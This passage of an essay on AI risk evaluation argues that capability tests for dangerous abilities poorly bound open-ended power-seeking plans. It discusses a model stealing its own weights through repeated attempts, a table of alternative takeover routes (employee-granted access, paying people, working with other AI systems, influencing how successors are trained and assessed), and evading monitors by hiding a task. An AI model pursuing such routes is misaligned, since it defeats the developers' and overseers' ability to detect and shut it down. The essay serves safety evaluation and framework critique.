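The third view's reasoning is sound for a single plan. Suppose a plan requires a model to steal its own weights, and evaluators find that the model succeeds in at most 5% of attempts against defences no stronger than the real ones. The plan then has at most a 5% chance of succeeding per attempt, however good the model is at strategy, because a plan can't succeed more often than any step it requires.

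But the limit weakens quickly if the model can try many times. Twenty independent attempts at 5% each give a 64% chance of at least one success, so the limit is useful only if people notice a failed attempt and stop the next one. It also weakens as models improve. If the model succeeds at every checkable step at least 90% of the time, the tests no longer rule out much, and the danger depends mostly on the strategy that nobody can test.

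The model may also have more than one way to reach its goal. For each of the six abilities, the table shows how the model might reach its goal without it.

| Missing ability | How the plan might still work |
|---|---|
| Hacking | An employee gives the model access, or it already has access for its normal work |
| Copying itself | The developer runs thousands of copies anyway |
| Persuasion | The model pays people or works with other AI systems |
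| AI research | Human researchers keep improving the model |
| Biological weapons | The plan uses no weapon, or people supply one |
| Long-range strategy | A person who wants power supplies the plan |

So no single ability in the table is necessary for every plan. Anthropic's policy describes a case in which a model used widely inside an AI company could influence how its successors are trained and how people assess their safety. The model could do this without breaking into anything or copying itself to another computer.

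This is a problem for frameworks that use one ability as a warning sign for another. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only the hacking category triggers OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. That trigger is not enough, because a model could do serious harm without skill at hacking by working within its normal permissions.

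Avoiding detection is more likely to be a necessary ability, because people can usually still shut down a model they catch early. Evaluators can test it by giving a model a hidden task and seeing whether a monitor notices. If the model fails to hide the task, that is reassuring only if it was really trying and the monitor was no better than the one the company uses. But a model doesn't need secrecy if people willingly follow its advice, or if it has gained so much control that detection no longer matters.

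Testing abilities that can be checked by results works best when the dangerous plan is narrow. For example, someone who can't grow cells and can't find anyone to do it can't make a virus, whatever else an AI has taught them. But when the plan is an open-ended one to gain power, testers have to list the routes a model might take, and a model that is better at strategy than they are may find a route they left out.
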